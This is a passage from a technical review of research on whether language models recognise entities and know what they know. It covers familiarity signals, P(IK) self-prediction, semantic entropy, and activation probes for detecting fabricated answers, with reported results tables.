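| Rare alias of a famous entity | Strong if the model can answer under that alias | Weak | Strong if the alias looks like an ordinary name |

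If the signal represents recall, it could represent either how much the model can recall about an entity overall or whether it can recall one particular fact. The point in the text where researchers measure the signal limits which of these it can represent. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the film's name comes before "directed by". The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the name can't depend on which fact it will need to recall. At most, they can represent the model's overall knowledge of the film.

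### Famous names with obscure facts

A model can see a name very often in training and still lack a particular fact about it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from the facts they know, reports that an entity's prominence greatly improved models' knowledge of its name but only slightly improved their knowledge of its founding year. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals. *LMEnt* (2025) found that among models trained on Wikipedia, larger ones learned more of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but gained little on rarer facts.

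Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared an internal signal with factual accuracy in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model. The questions asked who or what something was, and covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. At the last token of the prompt, Brzezinka measured how far the activity in an MLP was concentrated in a few neurons. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, the measure is

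$$\sum_i p_i^2, \quad \text{where } p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This is the collision probability formula, applied to neurons instead of answers. Brzezinka also computed the entropy of the same shares $p_i$. The table gives the better measure's AUROC for athletes and the number of famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were correct. The strict grader had no guidelines, and the lenient one accepted harmless omissions.

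| Model | Famous v. obscure real names | Obscure real v. invented names | All correct, strict | All correct, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The signal was nearly perfect in every model, even though the smallest model could rarely give five correct answers about a famous athlete. This is strong evidence against treating the signal as a measure of factual reliability. However, the counts of correct answers overstate the models' ignorance, because a model that gets each answer right 80% of the time gives five right answers in a row only 33% of the time. The strict grader also made no allowance for answers cut off after 64 tokens.

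The broad version of the recall reading is still possible. Brzezinka notes that the small models mostly identified the athletes correctly but then invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The signal could represent knowing who someone is, which requires far less information than knowing their career in detail.

If it represented more than that, it should also separate the famous athletes a model got right from those it got wrong. The results were inconsistent. A trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the 11B model, but the smaller group had only nine athletes. In several other comparisons, probes did no better than on shuffled labels.

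### Invented names

Surface features of the invented names can't explain why the signal separated famous athletes from obscure ones, since all of those athletes are real. They may explain part of the separation between obscure and invented names, where the AUROC should be close to 0.5 if the model knows neither group. The smallest model's AUROC of 0.699 is about what choosing the best of many layers can produce by chance. The larger models scored higher, so they responded to something about the invented names, or their training data included some of the obscure athletes.

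Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested much stronger models by asking them directly. In late October 2026, they gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna the names of 995 people with very widely read Wikipedia articles. The prompt asked whether the model knew a specific real person with exactly that name, and told it not to guess. Most figures also had four control names, each of which tests a different explanation for a "yes":

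- **Same first name**, with a different surname, tests whether a famous person's first name is enough.
- **Same surname**, with a different first name, tests whether the surname is enough.
- **Near miss**, which changes the full name by one edit, tests whether the model notices a small difference.
- **Synthetic**, an unrelated name matched for region and gender, shows how readily the model claims to know someone when the name has no link to the public figure.

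| Percentage | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures recognised | 92.7 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Correct occupation for recognised figures | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Correct country for recognised figures | 87.2 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| Claimed to know: same first name | 4.0 | 18.5 | 13.8 |
| Claimed to know: same surname | 3.3 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Claimed to know: synthetic name | 5.1 | 19.9 | 14.5 |
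| Near-miss name traced to the public figure | 66.0 | 95.3 | 79.2 |

Sharing part of a famous name didn't make a claim of recognition more likely. In all three models, the rates for shared first names and surnames were below the rate for synthetic names.

Gemini and GPT claimed to know someone by 14–20% of the synthetic names, while Claude did so for only 5%. Claude also failed to recognise more of the real figures, so it may simply say "yes" less readily. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this readiness from the ability to tell two groups apart:

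$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of real figures the model recognises, $F$ is the share of synthetic names it claims to know, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Claude scores $1.45 + 1.64 = 3.09$, Gemini 3.10 and GPT 3.23. By this measure, the three models are about equally good at telling famous names from synthetic ones and differ mainly in how readily they answer "yes".

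Some of the claims about synthetic names may be true. Wang and Song excluded a synthetic name only if it belonged to someone with at least ten Wikidata sitelinks, which are mostly links to Wikipedia articles in different languages. A model might therefore have been trained on text about a less prominent person with the same name, so the rates are upper bounds on false recognition.

The test of recall was also easy, because the models chose from 16 types of occupation, six options for country and five age brackets, and the people were among the most prominent in the world. High scores on such questions don't show that models that recognise a name also know detailed facts about the person.

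The website In the Weights informally illustrates how much recognition varies between models. It asks several models who a person is and combines their answers into a score. According to The Decoder's *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are*, names like Mozart and Taylor Swift get the maximum score of 996, while two of the outlet's journalists scored 175 and 262. Small models recognise fewer people, so the site's makers regard anyone who appears in a one-billion-parameter Llama model as highly prominent. They acknowledge that models can invent biographical details and that people with common names often get worse results. Common names are a useful case for the exposure reading because a model may have met such a name thousands of times without learning much about any one person with that name.

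### Misspellings and aliases

The last row of the recognition table doesn't count false claims. Wang and Song told the models to answer "no" to a near-miss name if they knew nobody with exactly that name, and to add the similar name if they knew someone who had one. GPT gave a similar name for 79% of the near-misses. It could evidently identify the famous person from a misspelled name, which is hard to explain if it responds only to how often it has seen an exact sequence of letters.

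But GPT seldom treated the two names as the same person. In another task, it had to label someone's occupation from a short text that didn't mention one. It gave the public figure's real occupation for 17% of the exact names but only about 1% of the near misses. For the exact names, the effect was much larger for people with steady attention on Wikipedia (30.7 percentage points above synthetic names) than for those with a single month of high interest (7.3 points). Longer exposure in training could explain this difference. The difference also suggests that names can vary a good deal in how familiar they are to the model, even when it answers "yes" to a question about recognizing them.

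An alias changes the name more than a misspelling does. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) tested 13 models on the same factual questions, using alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects for each entity. The examples below are from Pythia 12B.

| Name in the question | Fact asked for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| David Guetta | Occupation | DJ (correct) |
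| Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta | Occupation | Actor (wrong) |
| Stan Coveleski | Occupation | Baseball player (correct) |
| Stan Covaleski, a misspelling | Occupation | Actor (wrong) |
| José García Castro | Sport | Baseball (wrong) |
| Pepillo II, another name for García Castro | Sport | Soccer (correct) |

Both failures on occupation produced "actor", a typical answer of the kind one would expect when a model can't retrieve the fact. The models handled small changes in punctuation or accents well, common errors less well, and aliases and abbreviations worst. An unknown-name signal can therefore correctly predict that the model will fail under one name, even when the model has stored the fact under another.

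Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name, and each entity under any of its names, appeared in the training text of Pythia and two other model families. They then computed each count's partial correlation with accuracy, which measures how well that count predicts accuracy after controlling for the other. For questions that used an entity's standard name, Pythia 12B's accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.148 with the entity's total count and −0.009 with the count of the name itself. For questions that used aliases and other variants, the figures were 0.146 and 0.064.

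A model's ability to answer therefore depends partly on its exposure to the entity under other names. The correlations are weak, since 0.148 corresponds to only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. They also concern the models' answers, and nobody has yet compared the same counts with a known-entity latent. The closest existing test is Che and Li's alias experiment, in which copying the known latent's value to a rare alias didn't improve the answers.

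### Predicting whether an answer will be right

The idea that a model can know what it knows goes back largely to 2022 research at Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict this share from the question, before it answered.

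A 52-billion-parameter model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, the same model scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on story completion. Training on all four kinds of task raised the programming score to 0.881 and the story score to 0.853.

The predictions also changed when the prompt contained relevant information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave an 18% probability that it knew the answer. That rose to 78% when the researchers put an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The question was the same both times, so familiarity with its words can't explain the increase.

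However, a model could score well just by judging how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues therefore compared two models of equal size, A and B, pretrained on different data. They looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly.

| Average P(IK) | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

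Each model gave higher probabilities to the questions that it could answer itself, but only by about 6 percentage points. If the predictions captured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher probabilities to the same group of questions, so the result suggests that each model has a small amount of knowledge specific to it. In a further test, the researchers trained both models to predict A's successes, and B did as well as A. When they trained both to predict B's successes, B did better than A (0.872 against 0.846).

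Newer research on models' predictions about themselves is divided on the same point. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models about their own behaviour in various evaluations. On its measure of fit, a model's answers scored 0.27 against its own behaviour and 0.25 against that of other models, so they were almost entirely generic. But *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even though the others had trained on records of it. Neither result is about recalling facts, so they bear on P(IK) only indirectly.

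In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, the newest direct test of factual self-knowledge, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. They scored the replies with $d'$, where $H$ is now the share of correctly answered questions for which the model said "yes", and $F$ is the same share for questions it got wrong. Their published rates imply the values of $H$ and $F$ below.

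| Model | "Yes" when its answer is right ($H$) | "Yes" when its answer is wrong ($F$) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

These models, which newer ones have since replaced, could predict their own success moderately well. The percentage of correct predictions would be a misleading measure of this ability. Gemini's "yes" or "no" matched the outcome on 90.7% of the questions, but always saying "yes" would have matched on 92.7%, the share it answered correctly. The small open models were worse at predicting their success, with a $d'$ of 0.20 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.04 for Gemma 3 4B.

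The scores are also far below those for telling famous names from synthetic ones, which are about 3. The comparison is rough, because the models are different and famous people are an easy case. Still, a model can be excellent at recognising names and much worse at predicting whether it will answer a question correctly.

Park and colleagues also tried to rule out what psychologists call the cue-familiarity heuristic, in which people judge that they know an answer because the question sounds familiar. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%, but its $d'$ stayed at about 0.2. They then trained it on ordinary trivia with a method that rewards both correct answers and accurate judgements about them, and its $d'$ on the fictional questions rose to 0.65.

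The events are fictional, so this rules out familiarity from pretraining, but not from fine-tuning. An accuracy close to 50% suggests that the test included both halves of the set. If so, the model had already seen the questions it could answer, and could have learned to say "yes" to questions it had seen before, as the exposure reading predicts. A stricter test would show the model all the questions but teach it only half of the answers.

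A model can also abstain appropriately because of how a question is worded. Qwen3-1.7B seems to do this when a question contains a recent date. Some older tests used questions that nobody can answer, such as speculative ones, and a model can recognise many of these from their wording. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instead uses questions with definite answers that are unavailable to the model, including questions about invented entities and obscure facts. It measures only behaviour and explicitly does not claim that models have an internal capacity for self-knowledge.

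### What consistent answers reveal about training data

Researchers can also use a model's answers to infer what was in its training data. This is called membership inference, and it usually concerns particular documents, but Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, applied it to people and organisations. They gave a model a name and a list of related names as clues, then asked who or what the entity was. They repeated this with the clues reordered, some clues removed or a different sampling temperature, and measured how similar the answers were. They took consistent answers as a sign that the entity was in the training data.

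For people, the best version reached an AUROC of 0.97 on OpenLLaMA 7B, whose training data are public, and 0.94 on Qwen2.5 72B. The figure for organisations on OpenLLaMA was 0.89. But with false positives limited to 1%, the version that scored 0.97 found only 26.5% of the people in the training data, although another version found 72.5%.

The choice of clues makes these results difficult to interpret. For each real person, Zhu and Yang used 20 related names from that person's Wikipedia article as clues. They made up the other people's names by joining parts of two real ones, and took each of the 20 clues from a different, unrelated article. As a result, only the real people's clues made sense together, and Qwen's output described one of the other lists as a random assortment of names and dates. The method may therefore partly detect whether the clues belong together.

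Zhu and Yang's theory assumes that a model can't produce facts about an entity absent from its training data. They accept that real models invent such facts, but argue that the inventions change too much between prompts to look like knowledge. Templated confabulation is an exception. If all the clues point to footballers, a model using greedy decoding could call an unknown person a footballer every time. A better control would use people missing from the training data, each with clues from a genuine article about them.

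Even with better controls, consistent answers would show only that the model's training data probably included some information about the entity. They wouldn't show that a particular answer is true, or which document it came from. Inconsistent answers don't prove that a name was absent from the training data either, because a model can be trained on text about someone and still be unable to recall any of it.

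### Self-knowledge or familiarity

A signal can fairly be called "self-knowledge" if it predicts whether a model can answer a particular question, even when the names are equally common and the questions equally hard for other models. P(IK) partly meets this standard, since it predicted a model's own successes slightly better than another model's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Claude's mechanism for judging whether it knows an entity appears to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. A model could therefore report its knowledge correctly without introspecting on what it has retrieved.

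The term "familiarity" is enough to describe the entity latents in Gemma 2, the concentration of activity in Bielik and the claims of recognition by commercial models. All three separate well-known names from others, but none has been shown to predict correct answers among equally familiar names. For example, features for a familiar name were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it misattributed a paper.

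Researchers could directly test whether a latent represents familiarity or knowledge by using an open model with public training data, such as OLMo 2. They could pair names that occur equally often in the training text, where the model can answer a given question about one name but not the other. A latent for familiarity would activate about equally strongly for both names. If the latent were consistently stronger for the name the model can answer about, it would represent something closer to knowledge.

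## Detecting fabrication from internal signals

A detector of invented answers can work without measuring knowledge, because it only has to give inventions higher scores than correct answers. A signal of familiarity may be enough if most inventions concern unfamiliar names. Some detectors compare several answers to the same question and check whether they agree, without using the model's activations.

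### Semantic entropy

The best-known detector of this kind comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Ordinary entropy would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as two different answers, so the method first groups answers by meaning:

1. The model answers the question ten times, with random sampling.
2. A second model judges whether one answer implies another. Two answers that imply each other go into the same group.
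3. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups.

If $P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c P(c) \ln P(c)$$

Each group's probability can come from the model's token probabilities or from the share of answers in that group. Both methods perform about equally well, and the second also works with commercial models that return only text.

If nine of the ten answers agree and one differs, the simpler version gives

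$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.33$$

nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers give $\ln 10 = 2.30$, and ten matching answers give zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 2 70B, with five sets of questions. Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a probe on the model's final activations. They also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but few other biographies online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, turned each claim into questions and sampled new answers to them. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

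Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with the random numbers used in sampling. They exclude consistent errors, such as those a model makes because it learned a common misconception. Their definition therefore leaves out an invented answer that comes out the same every time, even if the model lacks the fact.

### When an invention repeats

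This method can miss templated answers if they share a meaning as well as a form. In one example, Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B for the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. The model answered once that it "plays a crucial role" in the movement of cells, once that it inhibits a process in cell division, and once that it regulates lipid metabolism. The answers share a form but differ in meaning, so the entropy was high and the method correctly predicted a confabulation. It would also catch the three different birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai.

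Fabricated answers that share the same content are a bigger problem. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked which sport Masahito Noto plays. It answered "baseball" three times, but Noto plays football. Baseball is a reasonable guess from a Japanese name, and the three answers have a semantic entropy of zero, just as three correct answers would.

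The footballer example shows how entropy can be low even when the model knows nothing about the person. If the model predicts occupations at their real frequencies, the entropy is 2.18 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 1.33. If a cue in the name or post-training raises "footballer" to 90%, the entropy is at most about 0.56, and ten samples that split nine to one would give an estimate of 0.33. A detector that flags only high entropy would miss this answer.

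Semantic entropy can also flag correct answers as confabulations. When Llama 2 70B gave the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, some of its answers included the exact day and others only the year. The answers were compatible, but the method put them into separate groups and so flagged them.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much repeated errors weaken detection. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. They tested detectors on these errors and on errors that varied, using trivia and science questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the range of AUROCs.

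| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the kind of questions it was trained on | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other kind of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy is largely true by definition, since answers that all agree have zero entropy and correct answers can't score lower. The probes also did worse on repeated errors but remained well above chance, so the activations contain some information that repeated sampling doesn't reveal.

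Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The questions came from general trivia and science, so many of these errors may be misconceptions rather than inventions about unknown names.

Darshan and colleagues used a weaker criterion, counting an error as repeated if at least two of three answers matched. By this rule, repeated errors made up 59–77% of the errors in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and LLaDA 8B, but only 16–30% in Dream 7B. A model that answered only from the frequencies in the footballer example would meet the criterion 39% of the time, so an error can count as repeated without being very stable.

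Disagreement between the answers detected repeated errors with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55, compared with 0.80 to 0.96 for other errors. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is partly circular, because agreement both defines the groups and serves as the detector. They therefore tried two other measures of how much the full responses differed. The gap was smaller with these, at 0.08 to 0.29. However, they still compare the same three responses, so they aren't fully independent of how the groups were defined.

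A better test used two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which start with a blanked-out answer and fill in its tokens over many steps. Using the steps of a single run, a classifier detected repeated errors better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, though they were still harder to detect than other errors.

### Agreement between models

Checking an answer with a second model can fail because both models may fabricate the same answer. If they learned from similar text that "footballer" is the most common occupation, both may say that an unknown person is a footballer. Their agreement then isn't evidence that the answer is true.

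On multiple-choice tests, shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. With only three wrong options per question, though, models can give the same wrong answer far more easily than in free text.

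The evidence from open questions is more favourable. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that produced self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5 14B. Of 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong, only 67 led to repeated errors in both. In Naser's citation data, titles given by two models were much more likely to be real.

The 9.6% figure probably understates the problem for unknown names. Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large as the Qwen model and may have learned many of the answers in training. A better test would use names unknown to both models and ask about attributes with a few common values, such as occupation or sport.

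A second model can also help by reading the first model's answer. Tan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B's answers to other models and trained probes on those models' activations. For self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Combining it with a probe on Llama 3.1 70B raised this to 0.879, but the Llama probe alone reached 0.874, so most of the improvement came from using a larger model that presumably knew more. Combining Qwen's probe with one on the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B instead still raised the AUROC to 0.845.

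### What a probe reads

A probe for fabrication usually computes a probability from the activations $h$ at one token:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Many studies use the same formula, but the meaning of a high score depends on where the researchers read the activations.

| Token | Information available to the probe | Earliest warning |
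|---|---|---|
| Last token of the name | The entity, but not a question that follows it | Before the model has read the whole prompt |
| Last token of the prompt | The entity and the question | Before the model answers |
| Tokens of the answer | The specific claim as well | While the model writes |

What a probe learns depends just as much on its training labels. If the labels separate known from unknown names, the probe learns to detect recognition and will miss false claims about familiar people. If they separate right from wrong answers, the probe can learn anything that predicts mistakes, including the question's difficulty or topic. Kazei therefore compared probes with classifiers given only the text.

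### Invented entities in long answers

The largest test of such probes used long answers, which mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to detect invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. They started with 2,280 existing prompts and added about ten times as many on specialised topics, famous people, court cases and scientific literature. The prompts told the models to include as many specific details as possible, which gave them many chances to invent some.

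Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence. The researchers labeled an entity as invented if Claude found that the evidence didn't support it or was insufficient. They trained a probe to predict these labels from each token's activations at a layer 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may lie in a single token, such as the last digits of a year.

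They also trained a more powerful version with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to the model. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

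The advantage was smaller for short answers from a smaller model. On trivia questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.94, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92. Probes trained only on short answers fell about 0.10 behind on long ones, while those trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

The success on mathematics is surprising because the probes had learned from invented entities, while the test scored whole solutions as right or wrong. They must have picked up a more general sign of error or uncertainty. Another result suggests that they don't depend on an internal record of knowledge in the model that wrote the answer. When one model read another's answer, its LoRA probe usually scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own answers. The reading model has no access to the activations that produced the text, so the probe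 must rely on how the reading model processes the text itself, which could include how familiar a claim seems.

The labels limit how much we can trust the exact scores. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. Obeso and colleagues also inserted 904 known errors into passages based on Wikipedia. Claude found 80.6% of these and wrongly rejected 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The method also targets only part of the problem, because an answer can falsely connect two real entities. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed a real ImageNet paper to Karpathy, who did not write it.

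Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer when a token's score was too high. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions, and fewer than 30% of its answers were right. Stopping the riskier answers made the remaining ones more accurate, but reducing fabrication meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this too unreliable for practical use.

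Outside researchers can generally study the strongest commercial models only through what they write. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 models as detectors, including on text about made-up entities. The stronger models generally expressed uncertainty more often, while some of the smaller ones tended to give a direct verdict. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether probes would work equally well in the stronger models.

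### A detector built from SAE latents

A probe on raw activations can work without revealing what it has learned. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, tried to make the detector easier to interpret by using SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B. They first looked for the layers in which wrong answers differ most from correct ones. If $a(x)$ is the list of latent strengths and $\mu$ is its average for correct answers, the measure is the squared distance

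$$E(x) = \lVert a(x) - \mu \rVert^2$$

The gap between wrong and correct answers was close to zero in the early layers and grew sharply between layers 23 and 35 of the model's 42, numbered from zero. The researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with physics. The measurement shows only that the latents differ more between wrong and correct answers in these layers.

They then calculated how much each latent in these layers directly favoured the wrong answer over the right one:

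$$C_i = a_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}})$$

Here $a_i$ is the latent's strength, $d_i$ its direction, and each $u$ is the vector that determines a token's score. They kept the 100 latents with the largest values and trained a simple classifier on them. The right answer is needed only to choose the latents, so the finished detector can score new answers without it.

On questions from HaluEval, the collection used for training, the detector had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for HaloScope, the best of the eight other methods. On TriviaQA, which it had not seen in training, the detector scored 0.80 and HaloScope scored 0.79. Semantic entropy scored 0.63 on HaluEval and 0.72 on TriviaQA. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper reports two different sizes for the HaluEval test set and, in an appendix, a TriviaQA score of 0.84.

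One of the latents connected to templated confabulation was most active when the model wrongly gave the year 1993. Others were active when the model confused similar figures, such as Tesla and Edison or Newton and Einstein. These latents may represent the content of frequent wrong answers rather than a lack of knowledge. A latent that promotes "1993" would be useful for detecting fabrication in a dataset where that year is usually wrong, but it could also fire when 1993 is correct.

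This could partly explain the drop on new questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends training a detector on one dataset, testing it on another, and comparing it with simple probes and classifiers based on superficial features. It also suggests working on narrower problems, such as detecting whether a model knows a given entity, instead of trying to detect all hallucinations at once.

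### Inventions that resemble recall

The strongest objection to detecting fabrication from activations is that they may show whether a model is drawing on what it learned about a subject, but not whether the result is true. Cheang and colleagues argued this in a 2025 paper first titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. Their argument concerns associated errors, which depend strongly on the subject's name. For example, a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago may use the same process as when it correctly says that he worked there.

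Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each type of error, they trained detectors on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
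| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Consistency of five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Page views come from outside the model, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be how obscure the name is.

Unassociated errors also have more similar activations than other answers do. At layer 25, the activations at the last token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 among unassociated errors, but only 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Cheang and colleagues suggest that when the name contributes little information, the activations mostly reflect the wording that the questions share. This would be an internal counterpart of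 templated confabulation, with different unknown names leading to similar internal states as well as similar answers.

The definition of associated errors may account for part of this result, because sorting errors by the effect of blocking attention to the name selects ones that resemble recall in at least one respect. It can't account for all of it, since the sorting didn't use the activations at the name, and probes there also had much more difficulty with associated errors.

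The scores are also above chance. An AUROC of 0.69 is poor, but it could reflect some information about truth, or at least about the risk of error. Tan and colleagues' probes scored higher on self-consistent errors, reaching 0.75 to 0.86 on familiar kinds of questions. The two groups of errors may overlap, but nobody has shown that they are the same, so the higher scores don't refute the objection.

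The objection matters more for well-known people. Almost all of Llama's errors about the least popular people were unassociated, so detectors should work fairly well on fabrications about little-known people. For the most popular people, about 29% of the errors were associated and therefore hard to detect. Claude's false attribution of a paper to Karpathy looks like an associated error.

### Ignorance and errors despite knowledge

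An associated error can occur whether or not the model knows the right answer. A model might say Obama was born in Chicago because it never learned his birthplace, or it might say so even though it answers Honolulu when asked differently. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these two kinds of error. They asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They classed the fact as known if all six answers were right, classed the question as one the model couldn't answer if none were, and left out the rest.

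They then changed the prompt to see whether the models would get known facts wrong. Some changes were harsh, such as giving false answers to other questions first. Others were mild, such as asking for factual and precise answers, which led Llama 3.1 8B to change its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across three models and two question sets, 4–24% of answers to known questions became wrong.

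When Simhi and colleagues added a stronger instruction to be factual, the models corrected 9–51% of their errors on facts they knew, but only 1–3% of their errors caused by ignorance. A detector that distinguished the two kinds of error could therefore help users decide when to ask the model again and when to look up the answer.

Their classifiers used the activations at the end of the answer to sort responses into correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance, with only moderate success. Accuracy was about 50% with mild prompts and 60–70% after false examples, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of this success may again come from familiarity, because questions that a model never answers correctly probably concern more obscure subjects.

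The source of the training examples also mattered. Many detectors are trained on wrong answers that someone else wrote and attached to the question. Simhi and colleagues compared these detectors with classifiers trained on the target model's own mistakes about facts it knew. The classifiers trained on the model's own mistakes were always better at detecting other mistakes of that kind. They could also often predict an error before the answer began. The generic classifiers, which had been trained on completed answers, did no better than chance at that point.

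This partly answers Cheang and colleagues, since activations can reveal some errors even when the model knows the relevant fact. But neither study combines the two distinctions. The difficult case for confabulation is when a model lacks a fact but has strong associations with the name, and a direct test would have to measure detection separately for such cases.

Large models also make errors of association. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) had GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models choose which of two similar scientists matched a description that included a fact ruling out exactly one of them. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity can't be Einstein, but a model may choose him because he is strongly associated with the theory. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, and the models often answered correctly when asked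 about the relevant facts separately. These are errors despite knowledge rather than confabulations, but they show that a strong association can still override other information in much more capable models.

### How many warnings are right

AUROC doesn't depend on how common invented answers are, but the usefulness of a warning does. Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If 100 out of 1,000 answers are invented, it flags 90 of these and also 90 of the 900 correct answers, so half of its warnings are right. If only 20 are invented, it flags 18 of them and 98 of the 980 correct answers, so only about 16% of its warnings are right.

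In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is invented, and the detector flags a share $r$ of these and a share $f$ of the correct ones, the share of correct warnings is

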